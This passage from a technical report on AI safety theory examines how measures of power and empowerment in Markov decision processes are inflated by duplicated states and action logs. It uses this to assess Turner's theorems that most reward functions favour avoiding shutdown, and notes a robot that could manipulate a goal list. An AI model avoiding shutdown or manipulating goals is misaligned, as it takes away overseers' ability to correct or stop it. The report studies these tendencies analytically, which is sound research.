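Ofer Givoli, who had commented on drafts of Turner's post, raised a harder problem. In his example, a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and a modeller includes the blog's contents in the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states. The model becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and with IID rewards every state has the same POWER. Givoli later generalised the blog to an action log and pointed out that one could be added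 to any environment. This is the same kind of inert record of past actions that inflates endpoint empowerment.

Turner's diagram shows the effect of the log. The agent has two buttons, and the log records ten presses. Each complete log is a separate final state with its own reward. If the log keeps recording after shutdown, there are 2^10 = 1,024 complete logs, half of which begin with the button that shuts the agent down. If it stops at shutdown, there is one log for immediate shutdown and 2^9 = 512 for staying on at first.

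| Model of the same visible world | Probability that immediate shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| No log | 1/4 |
| Log keeps recording after shutdown | 1/2 |
| Log stops at shutdown | 1/513, or about 0.2% |

Turner objected that it would be supernatural for a log to keep recording after shutdown. A security camera filming a robot is different, because a destroyed robot can no longer influence the recording. Givoli replied that the agent might still be choosing actions while its robot sat in a sealed box, unable to affect anything outside, which for most purposes would be the same as death.

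Turner is right that the two cases differ, but the problem remains. A log that stops at shutdown is physically ordinary, and it changes the probability more than the supernatural log does. The change favours his conclusion that agents avoid shutdown, but for a bad reason, since the extra options differ only in the entries of a record that nobody reads.

Givoli also argued that a detailed state can act as a log even if nobody adds one deliberately. If a state lists the position of every atom and the world's physics is deterministic and reversible, one could work out the agent's past actions from the present state, except where two actions had exactly the same effect. He concluded that the problem comes from the complexity of realistic states and not from strange modelling decisions.

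This is a strong objection to IID rewards over atom-level states, but its effect on shutdown depends on whether the agent controls the atomic detail. If atoms drift after shutdown in ways the agent can't influence, their arrangements are like random duplicates or a forced cycle, and splitting only Off makes shutdown less likely to be optimal. If X, Y and Z have equally fine, uncontrollable detail, the probability returns to 1/4 by symmetry. Shutdown becomes more likely to be optimal only if the agent can choose among many ways of being off, but a running agent can usually rearrange atoms in more ways than one that has stopped.

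### Goals that ignore the added detail

Turner agreed with Givoli that every state in the logged model has equal POWER under IID rewards, and accepted that, as a result, most reward functions over that model favour no particular kind of action. This is because a reward function that depends on the log can reward any sequence of actions, including pointless ones.

But Turner pointed out that we can also carry the original model's reward functions over to the logged one. These functions depend on the agent's location and ignore the log's contents. They give the same optimality probabilities as before, so shutdown is again optimal for 1/4 of them. Over the logged model, they are a very special set, far from the maximum-entropy distribution. In this report's terms, his solution is to use class-level rewards.

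Givoli objected that this treats the log as special when it is only a tiny part of a complex world. If it is unclear why adding one small object should abolish a general tendency, it is also unclear why goals should ignore only that object. Turner answered that structure matters, not size, because the logged model's state divides cleanly into the world and the history.

Carrying goals over protects the conclusion about shutdown, but it changes how one can use the theorem. Suppose that, in the model with nine duplicates, a class-level function gives each duplicate 0.9 and gives X, Y and Z 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These rewards can be arranged among the states in 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways. Only six arrangements give all nine duplicates the same reward, and all six favour shutdown. The orbit doesn't include the function that gives X 0.9 and every duplicate 0.3, because every arrangement has nine rewards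 of 0.9. But the argument for shutdown avoidance depends on exchanging the values of "off" and "X" in this way. One therefore has to decide which states are duplicates, apply the theorem to the unsplit model, and then carry the result over.

### Simplicity priors

Both men thought a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to reward functions with shorter descriptions, might help. Givoli wanted to weight each function by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it. He argued that functions that depend arbitrarily on the history need very long descriptions. With two buttons and ten presses, listing even one bit of reward for each complete log takes 1,024 bits. Turner replied that POWER and optimality probability can both include a simplicity prior, and he expected that, to a first approximation, this would restore the tendency to avoid shutdown. But he doubted this was guaranteed, because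 some rewards that depend on the history are simple, such as a reward for every press of the left button.

A small calculation supports both of them. Suppose each goal is to be in one particular situation and has weight 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description in bits. The goals "be in X", "be in Y", "be in Z" and "be off" are equally long and have weight 1 each, after rescaling. Specifying one of k duplicates takes log₂ k more bits, so "be in Off1" has weight 1/k. The k goals of this kind have a total weight of 1. If the duplicates are agent-chosen, shutting down is then optimal for

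(1 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 2/5

of the total weight, for any k above 1. Splitting Off still raises the figure from 1/4, but adding more duplicates no longer makes any difference. If it takes three further bits to mention labels at all, the total weight of the label goals drops to 1/8 and the result is about 27%. A simplicity prior can therefore limit the effect of duplicates, but it removes the effect completely only if no goal mentions a label. It also depends on the language of the descriptions. In a language with a short word for Off1 and none for "off", the prior would favour label goals.

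### States without parts

John Wentworth, who reviewed *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* a year later, praised its notion of power but thought plain MDPs were the wrong setting for it. In an MDP, the state of the whole world is a single object with no parts. Any action that changes anything moves the agent to a different state, and the model cannot represent a small change. This also makes it hard to describe resources, or several agents competing for the same thing.

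Wentworth preferred models made of many connected variables. His example was a strategy game in which players can create, move and destroy units and buildings. Over a long period, these details matter mainly through their effect on the quantities of a few resources. He suggested that generally only a handful of the variables near an agent affect anything far away, and that agents with distant goals will compete to control them. Turner agreed. He still liked that POWER depends only on the dynamics and not on how a state's features are described, but he thought more detailed theories probably should depend on features.

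Duplicates illustrate the criticism well, because in a plain MDP Off1 differs from Off2 just as much as it differs from X. In a model with parts, the label would be a variable that influences no other, so Wentworth's approach would leave it out of the handful that matter. It would also leave out an action log for the same reason. The approach needs no assumptions about rewards, although it does assume that agents care mainly about distant things. An agent that valued the label for its own sake would still want to control it.

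### From states to outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorem beyond states and optimal policies. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses among outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if some permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. Such a procedure then favours B for most settings, in the same orbit-counting sense. One example is choosing the outcome with the highest reward. Another is picking an outcome at random, which with nine duplicates of Off would shut the agent down 9/12 of the time. A procedure that always picks A, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable.

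The guarantee scales roughly with the ratio of the two sets' sizes, so it depends on what counts as an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. They first define rewards over the screen the agent sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room, because it can then reach more rooms, scores and combinations of items. If leaving allows n times as many final screens as staying, then at least about n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying.

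They then define rewards by four weights, one each for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player can hold. In their example, an agent that explores three more rooms can collect a sword as well as a key. The argument for leaving the first room now depends on swapping the weights of those two items, and it shows only that leaving does at least as well in the vote as staying. The huge number of different screens no longer matters, because two screens with the same items get the same reward.

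Rewards over screens and rewards over items both pass the duplicated-state test, because hidden labels appear neither on the screen nor among the items. Nine duplicates of Off with the same screen count as one outcome, and shutdown is optimal for 1/4 of IID reward functions over screens. Rewards over screens are still sensitive to trivial visible details, such as a counter in the corner that the agent can set before it shuts down. Rewards over items do not depend on the counter, but someone has to choose the items.

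### Does the number of outcomes predict behaviour?

A separate objection is that we can learn little about real agents from the number of outcomes, even if everyone agrees on that number. Thorstad develops this objection using Dreamland, his name for the network of similar states that he puts in place of shutdown. The agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave, and it does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

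Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by telling them about Dreamland. If sophisticated agents would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

The second half of the dilemma can be answered if the states of Dreamland are exact duplicates, because we can merge them into a single state and count again, which gives 1/4 as before. But Thorstad's states are only similar, and there is no exact rule for merging similar states. Suppose Dreamland offers nine final states that share a single reward draw with probability q and have independent draws otherwise. Entering Dreamland is then optimal with probability q/4 + (1 − q) × 3/4 = 3/4 − q/2. This is below one half only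 if q is above one half, so the prediction depends on how similarly agents value similar states, which the theorem does not address.

In his other argument, about permuted rewards, Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of permuted value functions that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have been a criminal. The same is true of dividing robbery into a hundred varieties. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that their count gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), argues that results which assume so little about designers show at most that designers need to use some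 judgement.

This weakens the inference from counts to behaviour, but it also makes duplicates less troubling. A designer who writes or learns a reward for "off" will rarely assign unrelated rewards to nine indistinguishable off states.

In a note added in May 2023, Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli explain in their paper that reward changes a network during training, but the trained network need not aim at reward. On that view, an agreed list of states and a realistic distribution of reward functions would not be enough to predict whether a trained agent resists shutdown. The prediction would also require knowing what goals, if any, each reward function produces in training.

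## Which of these changes are real gains in control?

None of these changes is a real gain in control if the split states are true duplicates. An agent gains control only if it can bring about a distribution over observable histories that it could not bring about before, and splitting a state into duplicates never adds such a distribution.

### The criterion

An observable history is the sequence of observations over a fixed number of steps, which in the two-outcome world is a sequence of lamp colours. Before the split, the agent can make the lamp blue throughout with any probability p, and red throughout otherwise. It can do exactly the same after any of the three splits. If B2 instead had a green lamp and its own button, the split would be a real gain in control, because the agent could also make the lamp green, which no policy could do before.

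*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines a history as an alternating sequence of actions and observations, and an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history. This definition has no states, so the unsplit world and all three splits are the same environment. The criterion here leaves actions out of the history, because otherwise adding a spare blue button would count as a gain.

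The criterion can be pictured as a game. A referee draws a target at random and tells the agent what it is. The agent acts, and a judge who sees only the resulting history guesses the target by a fixed rule. *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) proves that channel A can imitate channel B by randomising A's inputs exactly when A's user does at least as well as B's in every game of this kind. If we treat policies as inputs and histories as outputs, an agent has gained control exactly when it can win some such game more often than before.

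An agent can gain and lose control at the same time. Suppose a drinks machine gives water for the red button and tea for the blue one, until a fault makes the blue button give tea or coffee with equal probability. The agent can now get coffee half the time by pressing blue, but it can no longer be sure of getting tea.

Even sensor-level empowerment can miss a real gain. Suppose there are three lamps and two buttons. Each button lights its own lamp with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. A new button then lights the first two lamps with probability 0.4 each and the third with probability 0.2. The agent can now light the third lamp twice as often as before. But by the theorem of Ji and colleagues, empowerment is the distance from the best central distribution, here (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), to the farthest one the agent can produce:

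- For either old button, the distance is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.45 bits.
- For the new button, it is 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.06 bits.

The old buttons are still the farthest, so empowerment stays at 0.45 bits.

### Why duplicates add nothing

P(C | s, a) is the total probability that action a takes the agent from state s into class C. By definition, it is the same for every state s in a class of duplicates.

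Take any policy in the split world, even one that reads labels no observer can read. An agent in the unsplit world that knows which original state it is in can copy this policy by keeping an imaginary label:

1. It takes the action that the label-reading policy would take in the imagined state s.
2. The world moves to class C with probability P(C | s, a), which is the same whatever label the agent imagined.
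3. The agent draws its next imaginary label at random, picking state s′ within C with probability P(s′ | s, a) / P(C | s, a).

The classes and imaginary labels now have the same joint distribution as the classes and real labels in the split world, so the observations have the same distribution too. Conversely, an agent in the split world can follow any policy from the original world by ignoring the labels. The two agents can therefore bring about the same distributions over histories.

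A similar argument covers optimal values. Suppose each state's reward depends only on its class, and write r(C) for it. Start with V₀ = 0 everywhere and calculate the best total with one more step to go:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = r(C) + γ × max over a of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × Vₙ(s′), where C is the class of s.

The proof is by induction on n:

1. At n = 0, every value is 0 in both worlds.
2. Suppose that Vₙ has the same value for all duplicates in each class, and that this equals the original state's value in the unsplit world. Call it Wₙ(C). Grouping the next states by class turns the sum into Σ over C of P(C | s, a) × Wₙ(C).
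3. This sum is the same for every duplicate, and it is also the sum for the original state. The values therefore still agree at n + 1.

As *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes, the optimal value is the limit of these iterates, so the optimal values are equal too. With the rewards from the first example (0, 0.3 and 0.8, with γ = 0.9), the start state still has an optimal value of 7.2 after the split.

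The criterion also rules out gains from some splits that don't produce true duplicates. Castro and colleagues call two states trace equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same distribution over observation sequences from either state. The two starting states in their coin-toss example are trace equivalent, so replacing one with the other adds no observable history, even though they aren't bisimilar.

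### The contradiction in IID rewards

Under continuous IID rewards, almost every reward function assigns different rewards to B1 and B2, even though no observer can tell them apart. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the two differ by 1/3 on average.

A discrete distribution doesn't solve this. If each reward is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, k duplicates all get the same reward with probability 2 × (1/2)^k. This is 50% for two duplicates and about 0.2% for ten.

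The usual definition of bisimulation requires equivalent states to have equal rewards. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) has an example in which a state gets a class to itself because it is the only one with a positive reward. Almost every IID reward function would likewise put B1 and B2 in separate classes, because their rewards would differ. The IID test therefore starts from the assumption that the two states are equivalent but averages over goals for which they aren't.

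One of these assumptions must be wrong. The states may not be duplicates. For instance, if the agent receives its reward as a signal at each step, it can tell from the first reward whether it is in B1 or B2. The reward is then an observation, like the colour of the lamp, and choosing between B1 and B2 is a real choice. But if nothing anyone observes depends on the label, then the reward distribution is wrong for these states, and a single draw should set the reward for both B1 and B2.

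Someone might still care about a difference that nobody can detect. A collector may want the original of a painting rather than a perfect copy, even if no test could tell them apart. That goal is coherent, and whoever decides which canvas to hang controls something the collector cares about. The criterion is limited because it doesn't count this as control. But the collector's goal depends on one particular label, whereas IID rewards make almost every goal depend on every label.

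### Which changes are spurious?

The table classifies the changes when B becomes two states. In the last column, included for comparison, B2 has a green lamp and its own button, so the agent can choose a new outcome.

| Measure and original value | Agent-chosen duplicates | Random duplicates | Forced cycle | New green lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable-state count: 2 | 3, spurious | 3, spurious | 3, spurious | 3, real |
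| Relative reachability penalty for red: 2/3 | 3/4, spurious | 2/4, spurious | 3/4, spurious | 3/4, real |
| State-level empowerment: 1 bit | 1.58 bits, spurious | Absent | Absent | 1.58 bits, real |
| Sensor-level empowerment: 1 bit | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1.58 bits, real |
| POWER with IID rewards: 2/3 | 3/4, spurious | 31/48, spurious unless something that matters depends on the label | Between 31/48 and 2/3, spurious | 3/4, real |
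| POWER with class-level rewards: 2/3 | Absent | Absent | Absent | 3/4, real |

Four of the six measures assign the same value to two duplicate states that the agent can choose between as to two differently coloured lamps. Only sensor-level empowerment and POWER with class-level rewards distinguish the two cases.

Recent papers differ on which output the original definition of empowerment used. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives the output in Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 definition as a later state, whereas Abel and colleagues give it as a later observation.

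The fall in POWER with random duplicates is harder to classify, because a gamble can be worse than a certain outcome. When the drinks machine develops its fault, POWER falls from 2/3 to 31/48 if water, tea and coffee have independent uniform rewards. This loss is real, because an agent that wants tea can no longer be sure of getting it. Sensor-level empowerment stays at 1 bit despite this loss. With true duplicates, however, the agent can still get every drink it could get before.

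In an intermediate case, the blue button gave tea or coffee at random all along, and the modeller had listed both as "hot drink". Splitting that state lowers POWER from 2/3 to 31/48, but the agent hasn't lost anything. The original figure was too high because the modeller had treated a random outcome as certain.

### Labels that only one party can read

Suppose the agent can choose between B1 and B2, and a meter in another room shows the label to a bystander. The agent can't see the meter, so its sensor-level empowerment is still 1 bit, but it can send the bystander log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Whether its control has grown depends on whether we count the bystander's observations or only the agent's.

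Salge and colleagues would count only the agent's observations. They argue in their 2013 introduction to empowerment that an agent must be able to sense its influence to reproduce it, and they expect evolution to select against actuators whose effects an organism can't perceive. This makes sense for an animal that has to discover what its actions do, but less sense for an agent that already knows. Someone who posts a letter can inform the reader without seeing it arrive. If the question is what an agent can do to other people, their observations should count too, and B1 and B2 stop being duplicates once anyone can read the label.

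If only the agent can read the label, it has gained control over what it sees. Nobody else sees anything new, because the agent could have produced the same lamp colours with an imaginary label.

A random label that two people can both read gives them a real gain together, even though neither of them controls it. Suppose each has a red lamp and a blue lamp and lights the one the label indicates. Their lamps always match, and are both red half the time and both blue half the time. They couldn't produce this distribution by tossing separate coins.

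### Duplicates that differ later

Suppose B1 stays blue forever, while B2 is blue for ten steps and then turns green for good. They were never duplicates under the definition used here. The standard method for finding such differences, described in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, starts with all states in one group and repeatedly separates those with different rewards or different probabilities of moving into each group. With observations in place of rewards, the first round separates the colours, and separating B1 from B2 takes ten more rounds.

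The size of the gain depends on how far ahead one looks. If each state has its own button, sensor-level empowerment is 1 bit for horizons of up to ten steps and 1.58 bits after that. For POWER, suppose each colour has its own uniform reward, with b for blue and g for green:

1. An agent that enters B2 gets an average reward of (1 − w)b + wg, where w = γ^10. The better of B1 and B2 is therefore worth M = b + w × max(g − b, 0).
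2. As in the earlier calculation for random duplicates, POWER is (1 + the mean of M²)/2. The mean of b² is 1/3, the mean of b × max(g − b, 0) is 1/24, and the mean of max(g − b, 0)² is 1/12. The mean of M² is therefore 1/3 + w/12 + w²/12.
3. This gives POWER(start) = 2/3 + w(1 + w)/24.

POWER is about 0.686 at γ = 0.9 and 0.738 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. It rises smoothly because an agent with a low γ gives little weight to what happens after ten steps.

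The criterion gives only a yes or no answer. If B2 had a one-in-a-million chance of ever turning green, choosing it would still produce a new distribution, so the agent would have gained control. Bisimulation has the same weakness. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* points out that slight numerical differences can completely change which states count as equivalent. In the unread blog example from the debate over Turner's theorems, writing the blog gives the agent some control, though perhaps very little, if there is any chance that someone will find it.

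### A board of useless switches

Some states look different but are alike for every goal anyone has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed such a case in November 2026. A person stands in a hub with four rooms and has four possible goals, each of which is to enter a particular room. There is also a board of seven switches. A robot decides whether the person's actions control the doors or the switches, and the person has three steps.

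If the robot enables the switches, at each step the person can flip one of the seven or wait, which gives 8 options. Over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible trajectories, so empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. But the doors are blocked, so the person can't achieve any of the four goals.

If the robot enables the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hub. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, so empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. The person can now achieve every goal with certainty. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would still choose the switches, because they give about 5.3 bits more. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such a robot prefers the switches whenever there are more switches than goals, and that the difference in empowerment grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

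The result also holds if we count only final states instead of whole trajectories. With three steps, the person can flip up to three different switches, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 final patterns, or 6 bits. With the doors enabled, there are only five final positions, or about 2.32 bits.

POWER with IID rewards is also higher with the switches than with the doors. If the interaction never ends, a person with the switches can set the board to any of its 2⁷ = 128 patterns and leave it there, so POWER approaches 128/129 ≈ 0.99 as the person becomes more patient. With the doors enabled, the person can end up in any of five places, and POWER approaches 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The doors give higher POWER if rewards depend only on where the person is, because someone with only the switches is stuck in the hub and has a POWER of 1/2.

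The duplicated-state test doesn't rule out the switches, because their patterns are visibly different. By the criterion, enabling them gives the person control that the doors don't. The patterns are equivalent only relative to the four goals. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that this weaker equivalence can be enough for planning. If the optimal value of every action differs by at most ε between merged states, merging them changes the optimal values by at most ε/(1 − γ). In one of the paper's examples, four states merge into two without error even though they aren't bisimilar. The switch patterns have ε = 0 for each of the four goals, but a person with a fifth goal, such as spelling out a message on the board, would be worse off if we merged them.

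### How often do the measures agree?

The board is an artificial example, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was also a possible goal. They drew each action's outcome probabilities at random, with every distribution equally likely, and assumed the person would choose the action most likely to achieve the goal.

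The comparison covers three scores for each state. The first is empowerment. The second, "goal revelation", is how much an onlooker could learn about the person's goal from what happens. The third is a guaranteed minimum for goal revelation, based on how likely the person is to achieve each goal. In this simulation, the third score ranks states in the same order as goal attainment does.

| Pair of scores | Same best state | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) |
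|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 57.8% | 0.751 |
| Goal revelation and attainment-based minimum | 41.8% | 0.619 |
| Empowerment and attainment-based minimum | Not reported | 0.581 |

The measures agree much more often than chance. Two unrelated scores would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time, not half the time as in the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these agreement rates. Even when the measures disagree on the top state, they tend to rank similar states highly. The state with the highest attainment-based minimum was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

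The simulation's design also makes agreement more likely, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Every outcome is a goal, so it contains nothing like the useless switches. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A realistic environment would have far more outcomes, and most wouldn't be anyone's goal.

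### Influence and useful control

"Power" can reasonably mean influence, the ability to make a difference to what happens, or useful control, the ability to get what one might want. The switches give a person influence, and the doors give useful control.

The argument for measuring influence is that nobody has to specify goals. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a task-independent measure that applies equally to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. Any list of goals may leave out needs that an agent doesn't have yet. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that a different list would give different results, and that a robot told to maximise goal attainment could manipulate the list.

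The case for measuring useful control is that influence can be worthless. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of achieving goals, which they consider a key aspect of power. They instead consider how likely a person would be to achieve each of many possible goals if they pursued it, which lets them account for human error. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, whereas their robot would stop adding options once people became too likely to choose badly. It would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. In one example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks once before obeying.

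Useful control also depends on what people know. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that a person uses to achieve either of two goals, succeeding 90% of the time. If someone secretly swaps the two controls, the person never achieves the intended goal. Both outcomes are still as easy to bring about as before, and the person's influence hasn't changed. Someone who learned about the swap could again succeed 90% of the time.

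Yet the two ideas agree whenever one agent can bring about everything that another can and more. By Nasser's theorem, such an agent does at least as well in every game that depends on observable histories, whichever goals we count. The two ideas differ in cases like the switches and the doors, where each option allows something the other doesn't. To say which option gives a person more power in these cases, we have to decide which differences in the world are worth controlling, even if we measure duplicates correctly. Heitzig and Potham make this decision explicit by listing possible goals, but they warn that a poor choice of goals or of the model's level of detail could lead to "wishful thinking".

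## How can the measures be made to ignore duplicates?

The most direct fix is to merge duplicates before measuring. Once a modeller replaces B1 and B2 with a single state, the two-outcome world again has a reachability of 2 states, an empowerment of 1 bit and an average optimal value of 2/3, whichever split produced the duplicates. But merging works only for exact duplicates, and realistic models contain many states that are almost alike. The other fixes keep every state and change the measure. They make the agent's observations less precise, correlate the rewards of similar states, weight states by similarity, or define goals as sets of states.

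### Merging duplicates

A modeller can also find which states to merge by using partition refinement, which splits groups of states until the members of each group behave alike. Dean and Givan's algorithm accepts any starting grouping, so we can first group states by what the agent sees instead of by their rewards. In the two-outcome world, the algorithm then stops immediately and leaves B1 and B2 together. According to *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Dean and Greig showed in 2003 that the procedure takes a number of operations proportional to |A| × |S|³, where |A| is the number of actions. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the number of operations by about eight.

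Dean and Givan designed their algorithm for models described by variables, so it never has to list every state. Listing them all would be impractical for a model with an action log, where ten presses of three buttons already give 59,049 possible records. If the log is a separate variable that affects nothing the agent sees, no step of the refinement uses it, and the merged model leaves it out.

Merging still leaves some differences that no one could detect from a record of a run. In the coin-toss example of Castro and colleagues, one process tosses the coin before its middle state and the other tosses it afterwards, so the first has two possible middle states and the second has one. If each reading has its own terminal state, the first process has 4 reachable states and the second has 3. Refinement doesn't merge the first process's two middle states, because they lead to different readings,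 so the counts stay different even though both processes produce the same observable histories with the same probabilities.

A more serious problem is that merging requires the probabilities to match exactly. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that the numbers in a model usually come from experiments or rough estimates. Suppose B1 and B2 both have a 10% chance of turning red at each step, and a modeller estimates each chance separately from 1,000 trials. The two estimates will be exactly equal only about 3% of the time. The other 97% of the time, refinement separates B1 and B2 even though they are duplicates, and every score that the duplicates inflated is inflated again.

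### Measuring how close two states are

A bisimulation metric gives each pair of states a distance, which is 0 exactly when they are duplicates and small when they nearly are. The original version in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* compares rewards. For the duplicated-state test we compare observations instead:

D(s, t) = max over a of [ (1 − γ) × o(s, t) + γ × W(s, t, a) ].

o(s, t) is 1 if s and t look different and 0 if they look the same. W(s, t, a) is the smallest total needed to turn the next-state probabilities of s into those of t, where each unit of probability moved from state x to state y adds D(x, y) to the total. D appears on both sides of the formula, so we compute it by starting with D = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring every distance within 0.01 of its final value.

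Suppose B1 stays blue forever, while B2 has a small chance ε of moving to A at each step. We can calculate the distance between them in two stages.

1. A and B1 look different now and always will, so D(A, B1) = (1 − γ) + γ × D(A, B1), which gives 1.
2. B1 and B2 look the same now. At the next step B2 has become A with probability ε, and otherwise nothing has changed. So D(B1, B2) = γ × [ ε + (1 − ε) × D(B1, B2) ], which gives γε / (1 − γ + γε).

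| Chance that B2 turns red at each step | Distance, γ = 0.9 | Distance, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.497 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.908 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

These distances bound the error in value that merging states can cause. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the lamp's colour, the average reward per step from B1 and from B2 can differ by at most D(B1, B2). In this example, the difference equals D(B1, B2) times the gap between the two colours' rewards. At ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, a modeller who treats B1 and B2 as one state misjudges the value of B2 by less than 0.01.

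The table also shows that whether two states are nearly duplicates depends on the agent's patience. B2's distances to A and B1 add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, B2 moves away from B1 and becomes a near-duplicate of A, because B2 will certainly turn red in the end and a very patient agent doesn't mind waiting.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) removes the discount and defines the distance between two states as the value of a game. A challenger tries to expose a difference by picking one of the two states and an action there. A matcher replies with an action from the other state and pairs up the possible next states as closely as it can. The challenger scores the difference between the two rewards, and play continues from the new pair of states. Without discounting, the total score can be infinite. A and B1 differ at every step,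 so their distance is infinite, and so is the distance from B1 to B2 for any ε above 0. The paper also constructs one-directional distances that stay finite in models where the agent can always travel between all the states it doesn't eventually leave for good. The two-outcome world isn't such a model, because the agent can't travel between its two terminal states.

In some versions of the game, the matcher may reply with a different action. Suppose the left button in B1 leads to A and the right one does nothing, while in B2 the buttons are swapped. B1 and B2 aren't duplicates by the definition used so far, but the matcher can always answer left with right, so their distance is 0. Merging them is harmless if the agent knows which room it is in. An agent that sees only a blue lamp doesn't know which button to press, and this uncertainty would be missing from the merged model.

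Grouping near-duplicate states by distance requires a tolerance, which can be arbitrary, and the groups may still be ambiguous. If three states are in a row, each 0.1 from the next, and the tolerance is 0.1, the middle one can join either neighbour, but all three can't form one group because the outer two are 0.2 apart. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) give an efficient algorithm for checking whether two models are exactly equivalent. But they also prove that finding the smallest model equivalent to a given one within a tolerance is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every case. The number of near-duplicate groups can therefore be hard to compute.

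### Adding noise to the sensor

Sensor-level empowerment ignores exact duplicates without any repair, but it counts two shades of blue as separate outcomes if the sensor can tell them apart at all. Noise solves this by making similar readings hard to distinguish. Shah and colleagues add normally distributed noise to the sensor for a related reason, since the capacity of a channel with continuous outputs could otherwise be infinite. When the sensor reads a single number, their formula reduces to

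E = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits,

where P is the largest variance the agent can give the reading through its actions and σ² is the variance of the noise. An agent that can move the reading by about ten times the noise has 3.33 bits. One that can move it by only a hundredth of the noise has about 0.00007 bits.

In the two-outcome world, suppose B1 and B2 are slightly different shades of blue, each with its own button, and the sensor reports whichever shade is closer to its noisy reading. It never mistakes blue for red. Confusing the two shades has the same effect on empowerment as buttons that sometimes lead to the wrong duplicate. If the shades are 4.7 standard deviations of the noise apart, the sensor reports the wrong one 1% of the time and empowerment is 1.53 bits. At 2.6 standard deviations, the error rate is 10% and empowerment is 1.29 bits. At a quarter of a standard deviation, the error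 rate is 45% and empowerment is 1.00 bits. As the shades converge, empowerment falls smoothly to 1 bit, its value when blue is not split.

Ji and colleagues describe an extreme case in which empowerment grows without limit although all the futures the agent can reach are arbitrarily close together. They show that such an agent may gain almost nothing from its choices if rewards vary smoothly from place to place. Noise also prevents this growth. Suppose the agent can reach any number of points on a line, all within a distance r of their midpoint. The variance of its position can't exceed r², so its empowerment at a noisy sensor is at most ½ log₂(1 + r²/σ²). If r is a tenth of σ, this limit is about 0.007 bits, whereas a noiseless sensor gives almost 10 bits for 1,000 such points.

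But small amounts of empowerment can add up. If an agent can nudge each of 1,000 dust grains independently, by a tenth of the noise in each reading, it has about 7.2 bits of control over the dust and 1 bit over the lamp. Increasing the noise would reduce the empowerment from the dust, but it could also hide differences that matter. The alternative is to leave the dust out of the sensor, but then someone has to decide what the agent should control.

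The choice of sensor can affect behaviour as well as scores. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents, each maximising its own empowerment, and found that they formed two bands heading in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, each agent had a simple retina and tried to keep as many different views as possible within reach. That flock stayed together and flew in one direction. Shah and colleagues say that the precise choice of sensor matters, but the two flocks also had different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sensor's effect.

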